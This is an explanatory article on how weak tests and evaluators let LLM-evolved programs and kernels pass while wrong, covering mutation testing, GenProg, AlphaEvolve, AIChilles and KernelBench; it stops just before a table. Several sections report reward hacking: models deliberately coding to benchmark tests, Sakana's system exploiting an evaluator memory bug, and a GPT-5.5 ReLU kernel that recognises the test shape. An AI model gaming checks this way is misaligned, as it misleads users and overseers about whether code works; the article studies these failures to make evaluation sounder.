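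On the LeetCode programs, the tests ran nearly every statement but left half of the planted faults undetected. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a test suite covered every line and branch of a small Java program but had a mutation score of 4%, meaning that it detected only 4% of the planted faults, or mutants. In another example, a mutant of a date-checking function changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1`, so the function rejects the first of the month. The tests Llama 3.3 wrote typically tried day 0 and days well inside the month, which can't detect this mutant. When Wang and colleagues listed the undetected mutants in the prompt and asked for tests to detect them, the mutation scores on their two sets of programs reached about 89%.

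The newer models that Shi and colleagues tested in 2026 still wrote tests with large gaps, especially for error-handling code. When the researchers emptied an error-handling block, the models' tests detected the change in only 10% of cases.

Whether a high coverage or mutation score indicates that tests are good at finding bugs also depends on the code the model saw when writing them. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests from 11 models for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model wrote tests from the fixed version of a method and, separately, from the buggy version. A test detected the bug if it passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

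When models wrote tests from fixed code, those that reached higher branch coverage also detected more bugs. The correlation was 0.86 across only 13 model configurations, and it was weak among test suites from a single model. When models wrote tests from buggy code, coverage had little relation to bug detection in any comparison, partly because a model may take the bug for intended behaviour. For example, one buggy method wrongly treated two pieces of text as different because they had different Java types. A model that was shown this method wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, but when shown the fixed version, it wrote a test requiring the right one.

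This is a problem for LLM-evolved programs, because nobody knows in advance whether a candidate is correct. If a model writes tests by working out what `fib_int64` returns, the expected value for n = 93 may be the wrapped negative number. `fib_int64` would then pass the suite and `fib_exact` would fail it.

### What low coverage shows

Coverage is still worth measuring, because low coverage is a reliable warning. A test can't detect a wrong calculation in a line it never runs. The developers' suite for HSQLDB, one of the five programs Inozemtseva and Holmes used, ran 27% of the statements, so it could not check the other 73%. In the data from Just and colleagues, revealing tests that reached new statements killed 28 additional mutants on average, compared with 2 for those that did not.

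Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, point out that developers usually want to know how good their one test suite is and seldom choose between suites of equal size. In their study of many open-source projects, statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants better than block, branch or path coverage did. It also needs only one run of the tests, while mutation testing needs further runs for the mutants.

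For an evolved program that nobody has read, the list of unexecuted lines may be more useful than the coverage percentage. If the program has a special case for n > 1,000 and no test uses an n that large, the list will include the lines inside that case.

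## Why does search by test score favour programs that fit only the tests?

A weak test suite does more harm in a search over thousands of programs than when a programmer writes one program and tests it once. Even if wrong programs rarely pass the tests, the search will probably generate one that does, and will keep it if it scores well.

### The chance that a passing program is correct

Let c be the share of candidates that are correct, and f the share of incorrect candidates that pass the tests anyway. If the oracle makes no mistakes, every correct candidate passes. As a share of all candidates, c are correct and pass, and (1 − c)f are incorrect and pass. A passing program picked at random is therefore correct with probability

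c / (c + (1 − c)f)

As an invented example, suppose 10% of candidates are correct (c = 0.10) and 5% of incorrect candidates pass the tests (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 candidates, the 100 correct ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 incorrect ones. The fraction of passing programs that are correct is therefore 100/145, or about 0.69. Almost one in three passing programs is wrong, even though the suite rejects 95% of incorrect programs.

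The result depends on c as well as on the tests:

| Share correct (c) | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

A test suite that is good enough for an easy task can be a poor guide on a hard one, where few candidates are correct. Users rarely know what share of candidates are correct or what share of the wrong ones pass the tests.

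In the extreme case of the five Fibonacci versions, one is correct and all four incorrect ones pass the eight tests, so c = 0.2, f = 1 and the formula gives 0.2. Picking a version at random would give the same probability, so passing the suite is no evidence that a version is correct. Adding a test at n = 1,000 lowers f to 0 and raises the result to 1.

### When the fastest program wins

The formula assumes that the user picks a passing program at random. A search usually ranks the passing programs by something else, often speed.

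Suppose there are 100 candidates, 10 correct and 90 incorrect, and each incorrect one passes the tests with probability 0.05, independently of the others. On average, 4.5 incorrect programs pass, and the chance that at least one does is about 99% (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). A random choice among the passing programs would still be correct about 70% of the time. But if every incorrect program that passes is faster than every correct one, a search that returns the fastest passing program from the same candidates is correct only when no incorrect program passes, which happens about 1% of the time.

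A stricter test suite reduces false passes, but a longer search offsets this by trying more incorrect candidates. If each incorrect candidate has a probability f = 0.001 of passing the suite, the chance of at least one false pass is 9% among 90 incorrect candidates, 59% among 900 and over 99.9% among 9,000. In a search that tries a million candidates, most of them wrong, f would have to be below about one in a million for the user to expect no false passes.

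Wrong programs that pass the tests are not always faster than correct ones, but a search for speed can favour them. Every correct program passes, so the fastest passing program is at least as fast as the fastest correct one, and if it is faster, it must be wrong. The same is true of any other score used to rank passing programs. Wrong programs also have more ways to save time, because they can skip work that no test checks, such as handling an empty list or carrying extra digits.

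If only one false pass in five is faster than every correct program, the search still returns a wrong program with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, about 60%. If speed is unrelated to correctness, the chance of returning a correct program goes back to about 70%. If incorrect programs are slower, say because they do pointless extra work, ranking by speed helps the search return a correct one.

Independence is a less realistic assumption, because the model in an evolutionary loop writes new candidates by editing earlier ones. Suppose the 90 incorrect programs come in nine families of ten, and the members of each family share a fault, so they all pass or all fail. The chance of at least one false pass then falls to 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. However, once a fast false pass is in the archive, it appears in later prompts, and many of the programs the model derives from it will have the same fault and pass the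 same tests. This raises f above 0.05 as the run continues.

The speed assumption holds for some of the wrong Fibonacci versions but probably not for others. At n = 30, `fib_closed` calculates one power, while the loop in the other four does 30 additions. A search that ranked the five by speed would therefore probably return `fib_closed`, which is wrong from n = 71. But `fib_int32` and `fib_int64` are likely to be slower than the correct `fib_exact`, because NumPy adds single numbers more slowly than Python does. In C, where fixed-width addition is among the fastest arithmetic operations, they would be faster than any version with unbounded integers.

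A user who noticed the problem might add a test at n = 71. That removes `fib_closed`, but the next winner could well be `fib_float`, which is wrong from n = 79. A test at n = 1,000 leaves only `fib_exact`, and selecting for speed then becomes useful. It could then favour, for example, a program that uses the closed form up to n = 70 and exact addition after that, which is correct for every n and faster than `fib_exact` on many small inputs.

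### Repairs that delete the problem

Researchers who evolved programs ran into this problem long before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Some concern GenProg, a tool that repairs buggy programs by evolving changes to their code. Candidates that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring.

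MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

In another experiment, the score measured how close a program's output was to the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were still plainly broken suddenly got perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the text files, and the scoring code gave it and the others full marks because there was nothing to compare their output with. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which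 uses none.

Regular patterns in the test data can have the same effect. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The networks scored well while ignoring most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to do the opposite of what had worked last time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

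Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, by Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), is the best early source for counts. They re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE, for 105 defects in large programs such as PHP and Python. They also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting a statement, making a function return early, or forcing an "if" to go the same way every time.

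| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Defects originally reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 | – |
| Defects with a patch that gives the right output on every test input | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Passing patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 | all, by design |

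The drop from the second row to the third comes from weak oracles. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error and did not check the image. For PHP, the patched version of PHP ran the script that judged the tests. If a patch broke PHP so badly that the script crashed, the evaluator could count the test as passed.

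The drop from the third row to the fourth comes from inputs missing from the test suites. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 5 were correct. Typically, the test that exposed the fault was the only one that used the faulty feature, so a patch could pass every test by removing the feature. One patch left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, the fault was a badly written check for integer overflow. The tests included a case where the check fired wrongly but none where it was needed. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

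Kali, which can only delete code, found passing patches for as many defects as AE did and for more than GenProg did. It chose among at most 1,699 possible edits for each defect it patched. In three cases, deleting code happened to be the right repair. If such a tool did as well as an evolutionary search, the test score was hardly steering that search towards real repairs. In a 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, Long said Kali's results changed how researchers evaluate repair tools.

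GenProg makes only a narrow range of changes, while language models can write many more kinds of repair, including correct ones. The share c should therefore be higher today, and the ratio of 21 to 1 is not a forecast for current systems. But tests can still have weak oracles and leave features untested, no matter who or what writes the patch.

### Loopholes in numerical checks

A search can find mathematical objects whose computed score is much better than their true score. This can happen even though the problem is specified exactly, because the evaluator has to compute with finitely many points and digits.

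This happened in the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave to AlphaEvolve in their project. The goal was to choose a function g that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. The numerator is the smallest overlap, ∫ g(x)g(x + t) dx, between g and a copy of it shifted by t, over all shifts t between 0 and 1. The denominator is the square of the integral of |g|. Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so any score above 0.411 must be an error.

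The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

Suppose an evaluator estimates the integral of a function from 0 to 1 by averaging its values at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For cos²(10πx), every sample is exactly 1, so the estimate is 1. The true integral is ½, because the function falls to zero between each pair of neighbouring samples. Few people would choose this function by accident, but a search that rewards overestimates will move towards functions like it.

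Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with bounded heights and steps of a fixed width. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so there would be no estimate to exploit. If the steps have width h and 1 is a multiple of h, the evaluator could also find the smallest overlap by checking only shifts that are multiples of h, because the overlap changes linearly between them. The researchers didn't return to this problem, so it isn't certain that the change would have stopped the exploit. But they used step functions on several closely related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the published bounds, in one case with a function of 50,000 steps.

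Rounding is a separate weakness, and exact arithmetic removes it. In another of Georgiev and colleagues' problems, the score depended on where a function built from a polynomial last changes sign. They wrote a fast evaluator that used floating-point numbers but was, in their word, "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic, which stores every number as a ratio of two whole numbers. They present this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, not as a fix for a particular exploit. For a related problem about packing spheres, they found they needed extended precision and rational arithmetic.

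A test on grid points misses a function that is negative only between them, even with exact arithmetic. For example, (x − 0.505)² − 0.00001 passes on a grid of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, because its value is exactly 0.000015 at 0.50 and 0.51, the grid points nearest its minimum. At the minimum, x = 0.505, it is −0.00001.

Interval arithmetic can close this gap because it calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0.50 and 0.51, then x − 0.505 lies between −0.005 and 0.005, its square between 0 and 0.000025, and the result between −0.00001 and 0.000015. The range includes negative numbers, so the evaluator rejects the function. If the lower end of every range were zero or more, the function could not be negative anywhere, including between the sample points. However, the ranges can be wider than necessary, and the evaluator then rejects some functions that are never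 negative, unless it divides the interval into smaller pieces and tries again.

Some of AlphaEvolve's results still need a check of this kind. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere with certain exact averaging properties, and a set qualifies only if a particular error is zero. Georgiev and colleagues accepted sets with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call these high-precision candidates and suggest that future work use Arb, an interval arithmetic library, to prove that an exact design lies nearby.

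Testing very large inputs doesn't always solve the problem either. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for sets of N numbers that produce few distinct sums and products modulo a prime. For primes around a billion, it found sets that did slightly better than the N^(3/2) of the best known construction. The researchers analysed the program and concluded that the improvement came from N still being fairly small, and that it would become negligible as N grew. N is about the square root of the prime, so even a prime of a billion gives an N of only about 32,000.

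### Code written to recognise its tests

In all of these cases, edits produced the false pass by accident and selection by score kept it. A language model can also deliberately write code to satisfy a particular test instead of solving the task. NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed such behaviour in late 2025. It cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These rates don't carry over to ordinary programming, where a model can pass honestly, and newer models may behave differently. NIST argues that measurement should depend on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. Both kinds of false pass count towards f in the formula above. But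 code aimed at the tests is much more likely to pass them than code that is wrong by accident, so 0.05 would be far too low an estimate for such code.

### What a strict evaluator changes

The usual reply is that search pressure does harm only to the extent that the evaluator is weak. Novikov and colleagues say that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model. The formula supports them when f = 0, because every passing program is then correct, however small c is, so the fastest passing program is also the fastest correct one. Even thousands of wrong suggestions from the model would then only use up computing time.

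Mathematical constructions often come close to this ideal because they are hard to find and easy to check. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of more than 50 such problems and beat it on about 20%. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) also uses problems that require hard mathematical discovery but have answers that deterministic programs can check.

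With a sound evaluator, search can reveal mistakes made by the people who set the problem. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, and were surprised when it failed to rule out a few. From the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. They proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician, Tang, later proved.

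But a strict evaluator can only choose among the programs that the search produces. Qi and colleagues corrected GenProg's evaluator, added tests that exposed each incorrect patch, and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, the next run produced no patches. For most of the defects, GenProg's search space probably contained no correct patch. Another repair system could in principle generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space. Producing no patch is better than producing a wrong one that looks right, although it leaves the bug unfixed.

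The score also has to guide the search. For most of these defects, the original program already passed every test but one, so no candidate could score better without passing them all. Georgiev and colleagues met a similar problem when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch each other. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster than the obvious score, a count of touching cylinders. A user may therefore want a gradual score during the search and a strict check at the end to decide what to accept.

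Making an evaluator strict can take several attempts. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all the GenProg anecdotes. William Punch had less success when he worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

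Sometimes the overflow is in the evaluator. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a simulator that rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot. Almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that it overflowed to zero in the simulator, and zero force earned a perfect score. The braking software was useless, but the search had exposed an unknown bug in the simulator. Feldt went on to develop the idea of using evolution to look for bugs.

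## What happens when LLM-evolved programs meet inputs their evaluator left out?

Usually the only evidence that an evolved program works is its score on the evaluator's inputs. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a study of how 30 such programs behave on other valid inputs. Their tool, AIChilles, searches for workloads where an evolved program does worse than its human-written original.

The programs perform five tasks in computer systems:

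| Task | What the program decides |
|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | The order in which a database runs transactions that read and write the same data |
| Expert load balancing | How many copies of each part of a language model to run, and on which processors |
| Cloudcast | The cheapest routes for copying data between cloud regions |
| LLM-SQL | The order of table rows and fields in prompts, so that a model can reuse earlier work |
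| Prism | Which graphics processor (GPU) each of several language models runs on |

Three frameworks (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) each evolved a program for every task, once with OpenAI's GPT-5 and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Zhou and colleagues tested the highest-scoring program from each combination, because researchers report that one.

They had become suspicious after reading some evolved code for Prism. The original program has 45 lines and puts each model on the GPU currently under the least pressure. OpenEvolve's version has 66 lines and compares each candidate GPU with all the others before choosing one. For M models and G GPUs, this raises the number of steps from about M × G to about M × G², roughly 64 times as many on 64 GPUs. The program also ranks models by pressure multiplied by size, so it may place a small, busy model only after larger ones have taken the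 best GPUs. Engram's version has 456 lines and tries many orderings and swaps. Both evolved versions beat the original on the evaluator's workloads but did worse than it on some others.

### Searching for valid workloads

None of the five tasks comes with a list of valid inputs. The settings that define a workload are scattered through the evaluator as constants and default values, and some of the rules are only implied. In Prism, for example, every model must fit into the memory of one GPU. If a workload breaks that rule, no placement exists, so a program that crashes on it is not wrong.

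AIChilles first runs an ordinary parser over the evaluator to collect the settings. A language model then works out each setting's valid range and the rules that connect the settings. When Zhou and colleagues left out the parser, the model found very different numbers of settings from one run to the next. Finally, the tool runs sample workloads on the original program. If the program fails, the model uses the error message to correct the ranges, and one correction was always enough.

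This check removes impossible workloads, but it can't show that anyone would submit the remaining ones. The model also has instructions to vary settings that the original code fixed, such as the number of GPUs, unless the evaluator depends on the fixed value. A company that owns one cluster of 32 GPUs may not care how its scheduler behaves on 64.

The search for weaknesses uses four language-model agents, one each for crashes, running time, memory and solution quality. Each agent changes existing workloads to try to widen the gap between the two programs, and the tool runs both programs to measure the gap. Zhou and colleagues split the work because a single agent, after finding one crash, kept proposing variations of it. On Prism and transaction scheduling, the separate agents found three types of weakness, compared with one for the single agent.

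Even a specialised agent can waste time on workloads that look different but trigger the same fault. AIChilles therefore counts how often each line of the evolved program runs and skips workloads whose counts resemble earlier ones. Comparing workloads this way uncovered more distinct weaknesses than comparing them by path coverage or numerical distance. That makes sense for slowdowns, which often come from a loop that runs a million times instead of ten. The tool uses a MAP-Elites grid to store the workloads with the largest gaps, as OpenEvolve does for its best programs.

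### The 49 weaknesses

Zhou and colleagues count two workloads as the same weakness if they are of the same type and the evolved program spends most of its effort in the same function. Two faults in one function may therefore count once, and a single fault that affects two functions may count twice. By this measure they found 49 distinct weaknesses:

| Type | What the evolved program does | Number |
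|---|---|---|
| Running time | Takes longer than the original by more than a set factor | 25 |
| Memory | Uses more memory than the original by more than a set factor | 11 |
| Correctness | Crashes or returns an invalid result where the original succeeds | 7 |
| Solution quality | Returns a valid result with a lower score than the original's | 6 |

Only seven of the 49 are crashes or invalid results, and 36 concern time or memory. Like `average_c`, a slow scheduler is a false pass only if the specification limits time. Zhou and colleagues don't report the factors they used, so readers can't tell from the figure of 25 how severe the slowdowns were.

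The six quality weaknesses are the least surprising. All of these programs use rules of thumb, and each of two such rules will often beat the other on some inputs. AIChilles searches only for workloads where the evolved program does worse, so its count can't show which program is better overall, or how often an ordinary workload would trigger a weakness.

The weaknesses were hard to find with simpler methods. Zhou and colleagues gave four other methods the same six hours as AIChilles: random inputs, random changes to promising inputs, property-based testing, and a single agent with all the instructions in one prompt. All four received the settings and ranges that AIChilles had worked out. They came closest to matching AIChilles on crashes. AIChilles found up to 12 running-time weaknesses on transaction scheduling. None of the other methods found more than three on any task, and none found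 any quality weaknesses. On Prism, the AIChilles search cost only about $9 in Claude Opus 4.6 usage and took 2.4 hours of processor time.

Some programs had many more weaknesses than others. All six Prism programs had at least one. The transaction scheduler that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5 had nine, five in running time and four in memory, but the load balancer it produced with the same model had none. Engram's ten programs had only crashes and slowdowns. Zhou and colleagues think this is because Engram stays closer to the original code. Its transaction schedulers fit that explanation, but its Prism program was ten times as long as the original.

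### A list of eight and a batch of twenty

The clearest crash is in load balancing. Some language models are divided into many "experts", and each piece of text uses only a few of them. A busy expert needs several copies, called replicas, to share its load. The original program adds one replica at a time. Each time, it divides every expert's load by its number of replicas and gives the new replica to the expert with the highest result.

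AdaEvolve, using Claude Opus 4.6, replaced this with batches of up to 20. In simplified form, the new code works like this:

```python
def add_replicas(load, copies, extra):
    while extra > 0:
        size = min(20, extra)
        order = np.argsort(-load / copies)       # busiest expert first
        chosen = order[:min(size, len(load))]    # at most one entry per expert
        for j in range(size):
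            copies[chosen[j]] += 1
        extra -= size
```

With 8 experts and 288 replicas, `size` is 20 but `chosen` has only 8 entries. The loop gives one replica to each expert, then crashes when it tries to read a ninth entry. The inner `min` avoids requesting 20 experts when only 8 exist, but the loop still tries to read 20 entries.

With 20 or more experts, every line above runs without an error, so an evaluator that tests only such workloads would reach full coverage without triggering the crash. The boundary comes from the implementation, like the limit at n = 92 in `fib_int64`, so a tester working from the problem statement would have no reason to try 19 experts.

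The same shortcut also worsens load balance when the program doesn't crash. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 20 and 10, with one replica each and three more to hand out. The original program gives all three to the first expert, because that expert has the highest load per replica before each assignment (90, then 45, then 30). The highest load on any replica is then 22.5. Assigning the three replicas as a batch gives one to each expert, which leaves the first expert with 45 per replica. Zhou and colleagues found that the evolved program's balance got worse relative to the original as the number of experts and layers grew.

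### A scheduler that searches too long

In transaction scheduling, a good order reduces the time transactions spend waiting for each other. The original program builds one schedule from start to finish. At each position it samples a fixed number of the remaining transactions, estimates how much time each would add, and picks the one that adds the least.

The version from AdaEvolve and GPT-5 builds several starting schedules and improves them with a series of search methods. One of these explores many partial schedules side by side. It limits how many it expands, but each expansion ranks all the remaining transactions, so each step takes more computation as the workload grows.

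The program also stores the cost of every partial schedule it has examined, each labeled with a full copy of that partial schedule. Building one schedule of 100 transactions produces partial schedules of length 1 to 100, which together have 5,050 entries. For 1,000 transactions the total is 500,500, so ten times as many transactions need about a hundred times as much memory. The program explores many schedules, so it stores more than this. The original program keeps only one schedule, with at most 1,000 entries.

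A later stage tries small changes to the schedule and stops after a set number of failures in a row, so each success resets the count. With a limit of 100 and a schedule that allowed 50 successive improvements, it could make up to 5,100 attempts. Longer schedules usually leave more room for improvement, so the stage tends to run longest on the workloads where each attempt also takes the most computation.

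Searching for a better order produced better schedules on the evaluator's workloads. Zhou and colleagues point out that in a live database, a scheduler that spends seconds looking for a slightly better order can delay transactions that should take milliseconds. A user who plans a long batch job overnight might accept the extra seconds.

### Repairing the programs

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. They first added a warning about all four types of weakness to the model's instructions. In a separate experiment, they put AIChilles inside the evolutionary loop, where it searched each new candidate for weaknesses for 100 iterations. If it found one, the candidate received a penalty of −100 and the model received the workload that exposed the weakness.

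| Task | Original | Evolved | With warnings | Weaknesses despite warnings | With AIChilles in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | time, quality | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | time, memory | 2,832 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | time | 0.153 |
| LLM-SQL | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | correctness | 0.712 |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | correctness | 627.1 |

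Despite the warnings, every program still had at least one weakness. With AIChilles in the loop, it found no weaknesses in the final programs, but most of the improvement disappeared. The gain over the original fell from just under 20% to zero on Prism, and from just under 50% to 3.9% on transaction scheduling.

The lost gains were real on the evaluator's workloads, where the evolved schedulers produced better schedules. The penalty applied to any candidate that was clearly worse than the original on any workload the tool could find, and a heuristic that does better on average will often be clearly worse on at least one. Some of the lost improvement may have been a fair trade of running time for quality, which the penalty ruled out.

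The strict check did not always lower performance. The load-balancing score rose from 0.141 to 0.153, possibly because the model received the failing workloads as feedback and abandoned a bad shortcut. But Zhou and colleagues report only one final program for each setting, so the difference could be due to chance.

AIChilles both guided the search and evaluated the final programs. It finds no weaknesses in them, as expected, because the search selected for that. As with any other test, a long search may still favour programs with faults that the tool misses. Testing with a second tool, or with workloads from real use, would have been a more independent check.

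### Evolved GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Kernels are well suited to evolution because their speed is easy to measure and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can compute a reference answer for almost any input.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had discovered a memory exploit in the evaluation code (Import AI, 2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let it skip the correctness check, so a high score was no evidence that those kernels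 were correct. Sakana AI confirmed the exploit and said that the system could find others. In the statement copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company apologised and said it had made the evaluation more robust.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues followed up with *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in which they ran an evolutionary system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for LLM-written CUDA kernels. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the more than 80 tasks they considered flawed.

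An inflated speedup can come from a flawed task rather than a wrong kernel. In one such task, the program has to apply softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to a list with only one entry, so the answer is 1 for any ordinary finite input. The evolved kernel writes that 1 directly into the code, which is correct for those inputs, and runs 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

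Another kernel multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix and is 51 times as fast as PyTorch. Lange and colleagues list it because the PyTorch version does far more work than necessary, and the kernel's method, multiplying each row by one number, is mathematically sound. But the printed code appears to contain an error that depends on the size of the matrix. It processes columns in groups of 128, and if the last group is incomplete, it fills the rest with zeros, which are stored where the next row begins. For a matrix with 100 columns, the kernel may therefore overwrite the first 28 correct answers in the next row, depending on which write comes last. The error never occurs if the number of columns is a multiple of 128 and the number of rows is a multiple of 8.

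Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted a similar fault in a softmax kernel. The kernel fills unused places in a block with 0 instead of minus infinity. Softmax adds up the exponentials of its inputs, and the exponential of 0 is 1, so each unused place adds 1 to the total. For an input of three zeros in a block of four, each output should be ⅓ but is ¼. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so its output is correct. The kernel passed all ten tests with regular sizes and failed six of ten with boundary sizes. Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels by hand to resemble typical model mistakes, so these results show what a test can miss, but not how often models make the mistake.

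For Sakana AI's own kernels there is now a direct count. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, took the first usable kernels in the company's archive for simple operations that its system had marked as correct, 213 in all. Every one failed at least one check, mostly because the kernels accept only 32-bit floats and the verifier also tries 16-bit ones. Shah and Shrestha set those failures aside, since the kernels never promised to handle such inputs. Of the 213, 43 (20%) failed something else. The main cause was a new input shape, meaning different matrix or batch sizes, which tripped 37 of them. Nine mishandled extremely small numbers, four gave different answers from run to run, and only one returned wrong values in the main test of new inputs. (Some kernels failed more than one check.)

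Researchers disagree about whether failing on a new shape is an error. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) keep the shapes fixed in their tests because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) requires a kernel described as working for any size to be correct for every shape in its declared class, and recommends testing it on shapes that the search never used. The positions are compatible if the specification names the permitted shapes. A kernel written for 4,096 columns is safe if it rejects any other number, rather than accepting 100 columns and returning stray zeros.

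Changing the input values is less controversial. KernelBench draws its test inputs between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. ReLU, a common operation, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checks for the benchmark's input shape and, when it matches, returns the input unchanged. The kernel passed the standard check with a reported 374-fold speedup, but it fails when the inputs are negated. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied inputs by 3 and by 0.01, and their extra tests affected the results on 11.6% of problems. These kernels came from single requests to a model, with no evolution, but a search that rewards speed would strongly favour a kernel like this one.

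A loose tolerance in the comparison can also let wrong kernels pass. KernelBench's usual check accepts errors of up to 0.01 plus 1% of the true value. If every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass, so Lange and colleagues excluded tasks with such outputs. When Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 model-written kernels from a public training set, the usual check accepted 93.7% of them, and a version with a tolerance of 0.0001 accepted 84.6%.

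Stricter numerical comparison still misses other faults. In the same set, 39.5% of kernels failed a check regardless of the tolerance chosen. Most of these kernels returned an ordinary number where PyTorch returns infinity or "not a number". Without the check for this fault, the failure rate falls to 8.7%, so the 39.5% figure depends heavily on whether infinite inputs are valid. Shah and Shrestha argue that they are, because each kernel is supposed to replace a PyTorch operation exactly.

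Kernels in established libraries also have errors. *Racer* (2026) reports 82 bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 production-quality libraries, although such kernels usually come with tests that compare them with a trusted version on random inputs. One faulty kernel, hardshrink, should set every number from −0.5 to 0.5 to zero but leaves −0.5 and 0.5 unchanged, and a random test would almost never draw either number.

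## How much LLM-written code passes benchmark tests and is still wrong?

Most LLM-written code comes from a single request rather than an evolutionary search. Researchers measure its quality with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with tests, and report the share of tasks on which a model's code passes. They find out how many of those passes are false by testing the accepted code on more inputs or comparing it with a program they trust.

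OpenAI's HumanEval was the standard benchmark for several years. It has 164 tasks. Each gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description, and the model writes the rest. The tasks have 9.6 tests on average, and some have only one.

### Eighty times as many tests

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) presented EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to coding benchmarks. EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT a task's reference solution and a few existing inputs, and asks for harder ones. Three such prompts give about 30 seed inputs per task.

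EvalPlus then picks an input at random, changes it slightly and adds the result to the pool, about 1,000 times per task. It raises or lowers a number by 1, removes, repeats or adds an item in a list, and removes or repeats part of a piece of text. For 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also wrote conditions such as n > 0 so that the tool could discard invalid inputs. The reference solution supplies the right answer for each remaining input, and any program that gives a different answer fails, a method called differential testing. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task.

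Almost every score fell. The table converts the published percentages for three models, each with one solution per task, into numbers of tasks:

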